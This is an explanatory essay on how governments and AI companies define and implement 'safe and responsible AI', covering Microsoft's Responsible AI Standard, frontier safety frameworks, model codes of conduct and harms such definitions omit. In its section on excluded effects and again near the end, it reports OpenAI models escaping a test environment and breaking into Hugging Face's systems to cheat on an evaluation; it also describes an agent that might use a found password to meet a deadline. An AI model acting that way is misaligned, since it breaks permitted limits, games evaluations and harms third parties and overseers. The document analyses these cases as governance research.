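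Critics dispute whether the government was trying to reduce risk. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the order continued the administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion and was not a turn towards responsible regulation of risk. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very frightened by Anthropic's model and wanted to punish a company they had been feuding with. The limits placed two weeks later on GPT-5.6, a different company's model, suggest that the feud was not the whole explanation.

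The secrecy is a problem even if the motive was good. There is a case for keeping a test of hacking ability classified, since publishing the questions could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But those risks do not justify hiding the rules about who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal. When those rules are secret, a developer cannot know in advance what counts as safe enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government has treated two similar models alike. Suppliers can look up their duties under the EU's system, despite its delays.

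The American controls also cover a narrow range of harms. The order concerns hacking, and the restrictions rested on national security. Neither would give the government reason to act against a model that discriminated against job applicants or encouraged a teenager to depend on it. But the controls can affect people outside the United States. An Australian company that had built its service on Fable 5 would have lost the model in June 2026 by order of the American government, when none of the ten guardrails its own government had drafted was in force.

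## How do companies turn the phrase into rules?

Some AI companies wrote rules for AI before most governments did. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019, five years before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. Microsoft's Standard is the core of a responsible AI programme, which covers ordinary products and a wide range of harms, such as discrimination and bad medical advice. Anthropic's policy is a frontier safety framework, which covers only the strongest models and a few ways they could contribute to a catastrophe. Microsoft now has both kinds of policy, and in September 2026 it drafted a code for how its models should behave.

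### How a principle becomes a product review

The second version of Microsoft's Standard divides each of the company's six principles into goals (Microsoft, 2022). The goals for accountability, for example, include impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. Each goal has requirements, which are steps a product team must take, and Microsoft matches these with tools for carrying them out.

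One goal is that a system should be fit for purpose, meaning that it validly solves the problem it is meant to solve. This goal has affected products, even though it sounds vague. In 2022 Microsoft retired a feature that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces, partly because experts did not agree on what emotions are. The feature could have failed this goal even if it had treated every ethnic group equally.

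On Microsoft's impact assessment form, the team explains how the system will solve the problem, then lists the people it affects and the possible benefits and harms for each. A team building the bank's loan model would have to list applicants as well as the bank, and describe what a wrongful refusal could do to them. The accompanying guide has a section on brainstorming harms, which is quick but only produces the harms the team can think of.

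The form also determines whether a system needs closer review. Microsoft calls a use sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The loan model meets the first criterion, so the team would have to report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the next stage, using a face recognition case. A specialist called a Responsible AI Champ gathers the facts, checks similar past cases for guidance, and takes new or difficult cases to an expert committee.

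Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*, some requirements now always apply, while others apply only in certain situations, such as when a product uses AI agents. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses.

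One of the sensitive uses was Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can draw on a user's own health records. The product team worried that people would leave out important details, so it designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Someone who reports calf pain, for instance, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product, and Microsoft released it first to selected American adults, in May 2026. A general promise to be responsible would not have produced these precautions. However, the published case study gives no error rate or pass mark, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous answers would have delayed the launch.

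It is also hard to tell who can stop a product. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council of vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. A board committee follows the programme's progress. Senior executives can presumably cancel a launch, but they also answer for the company's revenue. The Office of Responsible AI specialises in the risks, and Microsoft says the office provides "guidance" in sensitive-use reviews. The report's section on release decisions does not name a reviewer with a veto, and it gives the number of reviews but not how many products they stopped.

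### What frontier safety frameworks cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a frontier safety framework. In these frameworks, companies decide in advance what to do about a dangerous model. A company names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company then tests its models, and if one crosses the threshold, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.

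The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; AI that speeds up research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models |
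| Threshold | Set separately for each risk | "High" if a model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, "Critical" if it opens new ones | "Critical Capability Levels", with less severe "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas |
| What follows | Anthropic explains the risks and its safeguards in Risk Reports | Safeguards before release for High, and during development too for Critical | Protection against theft and misuse, and a safety case |
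| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers, for some Risk Reports | A committee of the board | Mostly people inside the company |
| Changing the rules | Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections | Google DeepMind publishes a new version |

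The companies disagree about which risks belong on the list. OpenAI removed mass manipulation in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. Google DeepMind added it five months later. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and it concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but argued that OpenAI still had to do its part. The framework's first version had considered a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests, and such an ability would be dangerous even if it were hard to measure.

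The law has since reduced companies' freedom to choose which risks they assess. Those that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks don't cover it. OpenAI now has a second framework for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently.

Anthropic has changed its approach more than the other two. Its original policy matched levels of ability with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version relies more on published explanations. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself, and adds a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions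 more transparent and accountable. A detailed report can tell readers more than a statement that a model passed, but it is harder to show that a company has broken a plan than a promise to pause. The policy reached version 3.4 by July, so outsiders also have to check which rules applied when.

A company can also judge that a threshold has been met before any model has visibly met it. According to an amended securities filing from November 2026, Anthropic had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The company based this judgment on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

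Google DeepMind comes closest to the engineering approach, because its process includes an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case for each model before it can go into broad use. But the company both writes and approves the safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, welcomes the new, lower thresholds and stronger security standard but calls the governance section "thin".

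The most disputed rule on changes is OpenAI's clause about rivals, which *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked to growing commercial pressure. One argument for the clause is that strict limits on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model. The clause also commits OpenAI to first confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Still, it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard, especially if several companies adopt a similar clause.

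### One risk, from test to release

Hacking shows how OpenAI's framework works. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected target. OpenAI runs automated tests first and then, where necessary, slower tests with experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to treat the model as High.

If the answer is yes, staff prepare what OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and the evidence that they work. The group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and a board committee oversees them.

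In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for hacking. It explained in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. OpenAI released the model with safeguards in place. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitored use automatically, and reserved some of the most sensitive abilities for vetted security professionals.

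Six months later, OpenAI faced the same uncertainty one level higher. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A Critical model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Safeguards at release would come too late, because someone could steal the model beforehand or it could do damage during testing. When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough, so the framework required the company to halt further development until it had done so.

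In both cases, the tests did not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. A test can prove that a model can break into a system, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The company therefore has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI chose caution for GPT-5.3-Codex, but a company in a greater hurry could have read the same results differently.

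The judgement about safeguards is even less exact. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critical review of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Habli advises giving a degree of confidence with safety claims, which would address this weakness.

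### Rules for the model itself

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) applies to the models Microsoft builds itself. The company published the 37-page draft for consultation on 14 September and intends it to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, placed it among calls for "responsible AI that remains under human control".

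Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. For example, if an agent has to send a report by midnight but lacks permission to open one of the files, the code requires it to miss the deadline rather than use a colleague's password it found in an old email.

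A rule like this works differently from a rule for staff. A product team can read a requirement, and managers can discipline the team for ignoring it. A model acquires its tendencies in training, so Microsoft still has to train its models on the code and test whether they follow it. Training that rewards only finishing tasks would teach the agent to use the password.

Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, and calls a model "broadly safe" if it does not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this above even ethics, because current models can have mistaken beliefs or flawed values and fail to detect them. This use of "safe" is far narrower than the engineers' definition, since a model could accept every correction and still give a patient dangerous advice.

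Both companies prefer a model that people can correct to one that acts on its own judgement, because people can fix the first if its values turn out to be wrong. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on whoever is in control. A model that always accepts correction may also accept it from a manager who wants to hide a product's faults, so the people in control need rules too.

### The people who run the programmes

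Company rules depend on employees who can persuade their colleagues to follow them. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied some of these employees, whom they called "ethics owners", when many such jobs were new. They found that ethics owners were caught between outside criticism and beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented insiders are the best judges of what to do, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market limits how far a company can act on ethics. To be effective, ethics owners had to work within these beliefs, so it was easier to introduce a checklist than to question a product's business model.

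Later interviews found similar problems with authority. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many of their companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and individuals often took on the work on top of their official jobs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people in similar roles. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies centred on product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Employees who raised a concern took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

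These studies used small samples, and frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk. They also predate Microsoft's rebuilt Standard. Employees there now have a central office, reviews that product teams cannot simply skip, and a whistleblower policy that Microsoft recently updated to cover concerns about AI, which is more support than many of the people in the studies had.

Ali and colleagues also found that companies set goals in numbers and that ethics is hard to express that way, which still seems relevant. Microsoft reports that 99 per cent of employees have completed conduct training that includes responsible AI, and that its specialist team carried out more than 100 operations to attack and test its AI systems. These figures measure activity. Similarly, in a yearly count of reviews, one that persuades a team to abandon a harmful product counts the same as one that approves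 a harmless product in an hour.

### Why companies like narrow rules, and where they fail

Engineers can tell whether they have followed a precise rule, and a manager who wants to launch a product finds it harder to dismiss a failed test than a colleague's unease. Companies can also budget for the work of following such rules and show the results to customers and regulators. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rebuilding its Standard, so that one set of internal requirements could help its teams comply with many of them.

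Narrow tests can also reveal problems that nobody would have found by discussing principles. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team noticed that the model sometimes added children users had not mentioned, for example when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filters stricter to reduce the chance of showing children in worrying situations, and accepted that this would block some innocent pictures.

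Microsoft's own researchers found significant gaps in the validity of widely used measurement methods, including those in which one AI system grades another, and warned that these can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. A product can also pass a good test without meeting the purpose behind it. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, must ask for approval before sending anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. A tester can confirm that the request appears when it should, but it is harder to test whether someone who typed "deal with my inbox while I'm away" understood what they were permitting.

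Thresholds for catastrophe also leave out harms that are individually small. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The chatbot in the earlier example left 500 people a day distressed or dependent. They would probably never count towards OpenAI's threshold, because most such cases fall short of grave injury.

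Responsible AI programmes are better placed to deal with harms like these. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires product teams to limit humanlike behaviour and help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with extra protection for young people. To check whether a product complies, somebody still has to choose a measure, such as hours of use. A widower who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might be withdrawing from his friends or practising a language for a trip with them, but the number of hours would be the same in both cases.

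## Which effects of AI do the definitions leave out?

The discussion paper for the Australian Government's 2023 consultation, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", "does not seek to consider all issues related to AI". It gives effects on the labour market and skills, national security and intellectual property as examples of what it leaves out. It also excludes specifically military uses, but covers AI that has both military and civilian uses. The government already had many related projects under way, so it may have excluded these topics simply to divide up the work.

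Several of these subjects reappeared within months, in the Australian Government's interim response of January 2024. The response included a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life, based on a submission from a research centre on automated decision-making. Developers may use other people's intellectual property without permission when they collect data, and training a model harms the environment. Once the model is on the market, a dominant supplier may charge unreasonable prices, and the model's outputs may destabilise labour markets. Many submissions also discussed security, although it had been out of scope.

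Listing an effect did not require anyone to address it. An employer could have met all ten guardrails the government proposed later that year while replacing half its staff with AI.

### Five ways to leave an effect out

Few official documents state their exclusions this plainly. An effect can be left out of "safe and responsible AI" in at least five ways, and a scope clause like Australia's is the easiest to notice. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) gives a more recent example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. An independent investigation of the break-in excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions that had contributed to it.

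A severity threshold excludes real effects that are too small or too easily reversed. The Australian discussion paper proposed a concept of "high-risk" AI centred on impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", with surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. An illustrator's loss of a fifth of her commissions to an image generator would not meet that description, since she may find other work. If most illustrators lose that much, the effect is arguably systemic, but someone who assesses one product at a time will probably never add up the losses.

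Other effects are missed because testers look only at what a model produces. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from "contextual" tests, which measure human behaviour or effects on a whole system. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of developers relying on the first kind. Researchers had built two sets of sentences to check whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then adopted them as general tests of social bias because they record how strongly a model associates men and women with particular occupations. The safety document for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 applied a similar idea to pictures. Such a test can show that the generator draws nearly all nurses as women, but not whether a hospital stopped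 hiring photographers.

Tests of single outputs also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Towards Interactive Evaluations* argues that such tests cannot reveal risks that emerge over sustained contact with a chatbot.

A focus on users can miss the effects of AI on other people. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) sets out a Google DeepMind framework with three layers of evaluation: what a model can do, how people experience using it, and how it affects institutions, labour markets and the natural environment. A company that evaluates only the first two layers may find that its chatbot reliably refuses to describe torture and that customers like it. It would not find out how the work affected a contractor who read hundreds of descriptions of torture so that the chatbot could learn to refuse.

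Finally, a government can assign an effect to another law or agency. In its interim response, the Australian government pointed to privacy reforms, a review of online safety law and new legislation on misinformation. Submissions had identified at least ten areas of existing law that might need updating or clarifying for AI. One was copyright, where it was unclear how developers could use creative work for training and what remedies creators would have. A reader of the AI policy alone can't tell whether the other law is adequate.

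### What evaluations measure

Early reviews found that few safety evaluations examined AI's wider effects. In the 2023 review that Weidinger and Isaac summarised, 85.6 per cent of evaluations tested what a model could do, 9.1 per cent examined how people interacted with it, and 5.3 per cent examined wider effects. Rauh and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, then reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Socioeconomic harms, environmental harms, malicious use and harms to human autonomy were among the least covered. Popular subjects also had gaps. Of 95 evaluations of stereotypes and toxic content, 23 per cent measured bias through associations between gender and occupation, while few looked at age, religion or disability.

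The two counts overlap, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. They may also exaggerate how much wider effects are neglected, because a study of AI and wages that takes years counts as one evaluation, the same as an automated test that a laboratory can write in a few weeks.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made a newer count using a different method. They collected 186 developer reports published at model release and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each developer report on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation detailed enough to understand and put in context.

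| Subject | Developers' reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Interviews with ten people from AI developers suggest that sensitive content did best because it is easier to measure than most other subjects and because companies worry that an offensive answer will damage their reputation. One interviewee from a commercial developer said that evaluations of social impact often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business figures or "if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common that attitude is, but it fits the pattern in the reports.

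Outside evaluations were much more detailed, with an average score of 2.64 against 0.77 for developers. Part of the difference arises because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any subject it skipped. They scored only whether developers reported an evaluation and in how much detail, so a high score does not mean the evaluation was good.

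Reuel and colleagues also left inequality, the concentration of authority and effects on jobs out of their count, because these depend on how people deploy a model and its developer often can't assess them in advance. They excluded joint tests with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. The figures therefore measure gaps in reporting on social impact, not how thoroughly companies test for catastrophic risks.

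Governments discuss the social effects of AI more than evaluators measure them. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) cites a comparison of 43 national AI strategies with the international indices that track AI development. Social impact appeared in the strategies but was largely missing from the indices. The paper also cites a preliminary analysis of just over 100 safety evaluations, which concluded that no single evaluation could reliably show an AI system's effect on society. To judge AI's effect on misinformation, for example, researchers would have to know how accurate its answers are, what users come to believe, and whether public opinion has changed as a result.

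### Jobs and bargaining power

AI can work as its makers intend and still have consequences that they did not intend but could have foreseen. In its interim response, the Australian government gave AI that helps "automate internal business processes" as an example of a use that needs no regulatory response. This is sensible if the concern is malfunction, since a program that sorts invoices is unlikely to injure anyone, but the clerks who used to sort them may lose their jobs because the program works. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, regards such cases as more urgent than technical failures.

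The EU's AI Act deals with employment mainly as an area where AI could lead to unfair decisions. A company that uses AI to decide which call-centre workers to dismiss must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. If it replaces the entire call centre with a chatbot, more people lose their jobs, but the AI hasn't chosen whom to dismiss, so the company's main duty under the Act may be to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine.

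AI can also weaken workers' bargaining power without anyone being dismissed. If an employer could plausibly automate a job, the person doing it may accept a smaller pay rise or worse shifts. No test of the software would detect this, and an economist might struggle to separate it from other pressures on pay. Fourie mentions that heavy use of AI could also erode people's skills, which would make them easier to replace.

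Some documents do address these effects, including the AFL-CIO's principles, the 2025 version of China's safety framework and the OECD's principles (under labour rights).

### Creators' rights

A tester can check whether a model reproduces passages from a novel. Reuel and colleagues classify the unauthorised reproduction of copyrighted work under privacy and data protection, a subject that 83 per cent of developers' reports skipped. But even a thorough check would miss the effect on a novelist whose books helped train a model that never copies a sentence but now produces hundreds of competing stories in her genre. Testing outputs cannot settle whether the developer owes her anything, which is a question for copyright law.

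Before she can make a claim, she needs to find out that the developer used her books, and only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from. Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting datasets, but Reuel and colleagues note that developers have been slow to adopt some of them, probably because they fear revealing that they used data unlawfully.

The EU has gone further than most governments on copyright and training data. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary need not list every book, so a novelist whose work was used may still not find her name in it.

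### Energy and water

Developers once reported much more about environmental impact than they do now. Reuel and colleagues' average score for environmental reporting on newly released models was between 1.4 and 2.3 out of 3 in the last three quarters of 2022, and stayed below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. Each of these quarters includes between 4 and 22 models, so a single company can move the average, but the decline is too large and has lasted too long for that to be the only explanation.

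The differences between companies also suggest that many could report more. Meta's reports averaged 2.75 on this subject and Anthropic's averaged zero. Anthropic's reports gave readers no way to find out whether its models used more energy than Meta's. An interviewee from a commercial developer called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing.

Outsiders can estimate some of the missing figures if they know how much computing a developer used and where. The same amount of electricity causes very different emissions in a region that burns coal and one that relies on hydropower. Some data-centre operators, however, won't disclose so much as a postcode. Water gets even less attention. Reuel and colleagues list power consumption, carbon emissions and hardware as examples for environmental evaluations, so a developer could score well without mentioning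 the water that cools its data centres.

The New Delhi declaration discusses energy use, and the EU's AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption. But that documentation is for regulators, and the Act gives people who live near a data centre no general right to see it.

### Data workers' conditions

People label the examples that models learn from, filter out disturbing material and judge whether answers are acceptable. Companies often outsource this work to poorly paid workers with little job security, and it can cause psychological harm. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports gave any information about this work, and Reuel and colleagues found almost no outside evaluations to fill the gap. Outsiders can hardly evaluate the work unless companies disclose how many labellers they use, in which countries and for which tasks.

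Reuel and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a lack of reliable methods. That may be true of psychological harm, but a company can fairly easily measure hourly pay, working hours and access to counselling. Organisations such as the Oxford Internet Institute have already published standards for fair work.

This omission also makes some safety claims misleading. A company can make a chatbot less likely to produce violent text by having more people read violent text, so harm to those readers may rise while the company reports an improvement for another group. The OECD's voluntary due diligence guidance does cover companies that label data.

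### Concentration of power

The Australian interim response treats concentration mainly as a competition problem, in which one or a few dominant products lead to high prices, unfair contracts and unequal access. Reuel and colleagues add that a few organisations control most of the computing power needed for advanced models, which keeps others from developing them or repeating their experiments. The UN's scientific panel also warned about the concentration of power in a few firms.

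Political power is harder to include in any definition of safety. If a government came to rely on one company's model to run its tax office, hospitals and border checks, the company would have considerable influence over the next contract, or over a minister who wanted to regulate it, even if the model passed every test for bias and hacking. A buyer would find this risk by looking at its other suppliers and the terms of its contract, not by testing the model.

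Rules for responsible AI can add to the problem. Reuel and colleagues want more reporting but warn that new requirements could burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries the most. A company with hundreds of compliance staff can meet a new reporting requirement more easily than a university team can.

### Military use

Australia's discussion paper set military uses aside, and so does the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The boundary is hard to maintain because the same general-purpose model might summarise emails for an insurance company and intelligence reports for an army.

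Inglesant, writing for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, says company policies changed quickly. Early in 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on using its models for weapons development and military purposes. By October it was ready to work on national security, and in December it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to develop systems against drones. Inglesant sees this as a departure from OpenAI's charter, which promises to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI answered that democratic countries should lead in AI, and a system that shoots down drones may well save lives.

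The engineering definition helps only a little with this disagreement. Fewer errors would make a targeting system safer for civilians, but the person it correctly identifies is still meant to die. Whether that killing is justified depends on the war and the law of armed conflict. The American military's 2026 memo does at least cover these uses under the name "Responsible AI".

### Benefits

Most of this criticism concerns missing harms, but Fourie objects that discussions of responsible AI also leave out benefits. Fourie argues that policies start from an AI system and its risks, even when their ultimate purpose is human wellbeing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has no mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside risks. Fourie accepts the need to control risks and proposes also assessing what a system would allow people to do or become.

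Leaving out benefits could change a decision. Suppose a clinic without a specialist considers a tool that misses one in 20 cases of an eye disease, while its current staff miss one in five. An assessment based only on the tool's failures might lead the clinic to reject it, and more patients would lose their sight. But companies already advertise the benefits of their products, so an official assessment would need evidence of benefits as good as the evidence it requires for harms.

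### The human rights argument

Domino and Weedon want to begin with the people affected. Writing in September 2026, just after the leaders of top AI companies had published warnings about future catastrophes, they asked what AI was already doing to people, communities and their rights. They argue that companies and other institutions with their own purposes choose which risks to name, though much discussion treats risk as an objective property of a model that experts can measure and reduce. When people see a risk that way, managing it becomes a job for the developer and its technical evaluators, and questions about whose rights it has affected, who is accountable and how victims can get a remedy receive less attention.

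They support this with two events from the summer of 2026. When the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the discussion was about the model's abilities and the right thresholds for risk. Domino and Weedon thought it neglected the weaknesses of the institutions involved and the consequences for users and developers. In the Hugging Face case, news reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May, which makes it harder to treat the break-in as something the software did on its own.

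The Hugging Face case is good evidence that talk of runaway machines can distract from human decisions. It is weaker evidence against technical inquiries, because the independent investigators documented many of those decisions. But their scope did not extend to assessing how the company was governed.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) proposed human rights as values that people across cultures already recognise, and called for research to focus on the people harmed rather than the biases of machines. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* gives the example of AI tools in welfare systems that threatened people's right to essential services. Even a tool with a low error rate could leave some people without their payments.

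Official support grew in the autumn of 2026. On 2 October, MAP-AI, a project on public participation in AI governance, published an open letter backed by 80 organisations and experts, asking for human rights to be central. Four days later, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. This shows that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, but it does not commit governments to changing national law.

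A rights approach can give future harms as much weight as present ones, since extinction would violate everybody's right to life. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, raised both concerns in an open letter in September. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", both for addressing existing harms and for preventing advanced models from getting around human safeguards.

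Human rights cover the omitted effects best when an identifiable person has a claim against somebody, as with a content moderator's unsafe working conditions or a welfare claimant's lost payments. They are harder to apply when a company lawfully replaces its clerks, or when thousands of data centres each add a little to a country's emissions. Many people would want a government to respond to those effects even if a court found that nobody's rights had been violated.

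### Does it matter if another body is responsible?

Defenders of a narrow definition reply that leaving an effect out of "safety" is harmless if another body has the power and the duty to deal with it. The American workplace safety agency, for example, can leave discrimination to another agency. Weidinger and Isaac proposed a similar division of labour for AI, in which developers would test what models can do, the makers of applications and public authorities would study how the models work for users, and a broader group would assess effects on society.

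Discrimination in Britain is a useful test of this reply, because others were responsible for it on paper when the renamed AI Security Institute dropped bias from its aims. The government said that the technology department was handling bias through other work. Britain also has laws on discrimination and data protection, special duties for public bodies, and regulators to enforce them.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from several parties and both houses, reported on how well these arrangements protect people. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), identifies problems before, during and after the use of an AI system, including a lack of transparency, uncertain legal liability and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)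 summarises the committee's conclusion that the existing legal and regulatory framework is ill-equipped to prevent or respond to these harms.

If a program rejects a job application from a woman in Leeds, discrimination law may well protect her, but first she has to learn that the employer used AI. She then needs evidence that the program treated women worse. The employer may not have that evidence if it bought the program from another company, which built it on a third company's model. If she complains, she may have to work out which regulator is responsible. The law gives her a right, but she could easily fail at any of these steps.

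So if the committee is correct, the reply does not currently hold for discrimination in Britain. The government has defended relying largely on existing regulators, and a parliamentary committee can only recommend a change. The committee wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, and rules for the whole supply chain, so that someone has both the duty and the means to act. This remedy is still compatible with a narrow meaning of "safety". The regulator's power to make all three companies hand over their records would matter much more to the applicant than whether the new law called discrimination a safety problem.

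## Why do critics say the phrase hides narrow practices?

All three companies behind the hiring program in Leeds could advertise "safe and responsible AI" and cite a practice to support the claim. The developer of the underlying model may have tested whether it gives people help with weapons, the software company may have encrypted the applicants' data, and the employer may have sent its managers on a training course. A critic could still say the phrase hides how narrow these practices are if none of the companies checked whether the program ranks women below equally qualified men.

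Critics accuse a company of making a public claim, doing something narrower than the claim suggests, and gaining from the difference. The gain may be customers' trust, easier recruitment or lighter regulation. Critics can usually document the claim, but they often need inside information to establish what the company did. The gain is hardest to prove because it depends on what customers and ministers would have done if the company had described its work more modestly.

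In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. Critics who allege safety washing make the same accusation about the language of safety. Both terms are modeled on "greenwashing", a word from the 1980s for misleading environmental claims.

"AI washing" sounds similar but usually means false advertising about the use of AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that rebrands a rule-based program as "AI-powered". The paper also counts an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as AI washing, so the terms overlap a little. Still, a company can lie about using AI without making any claim about its ethics.

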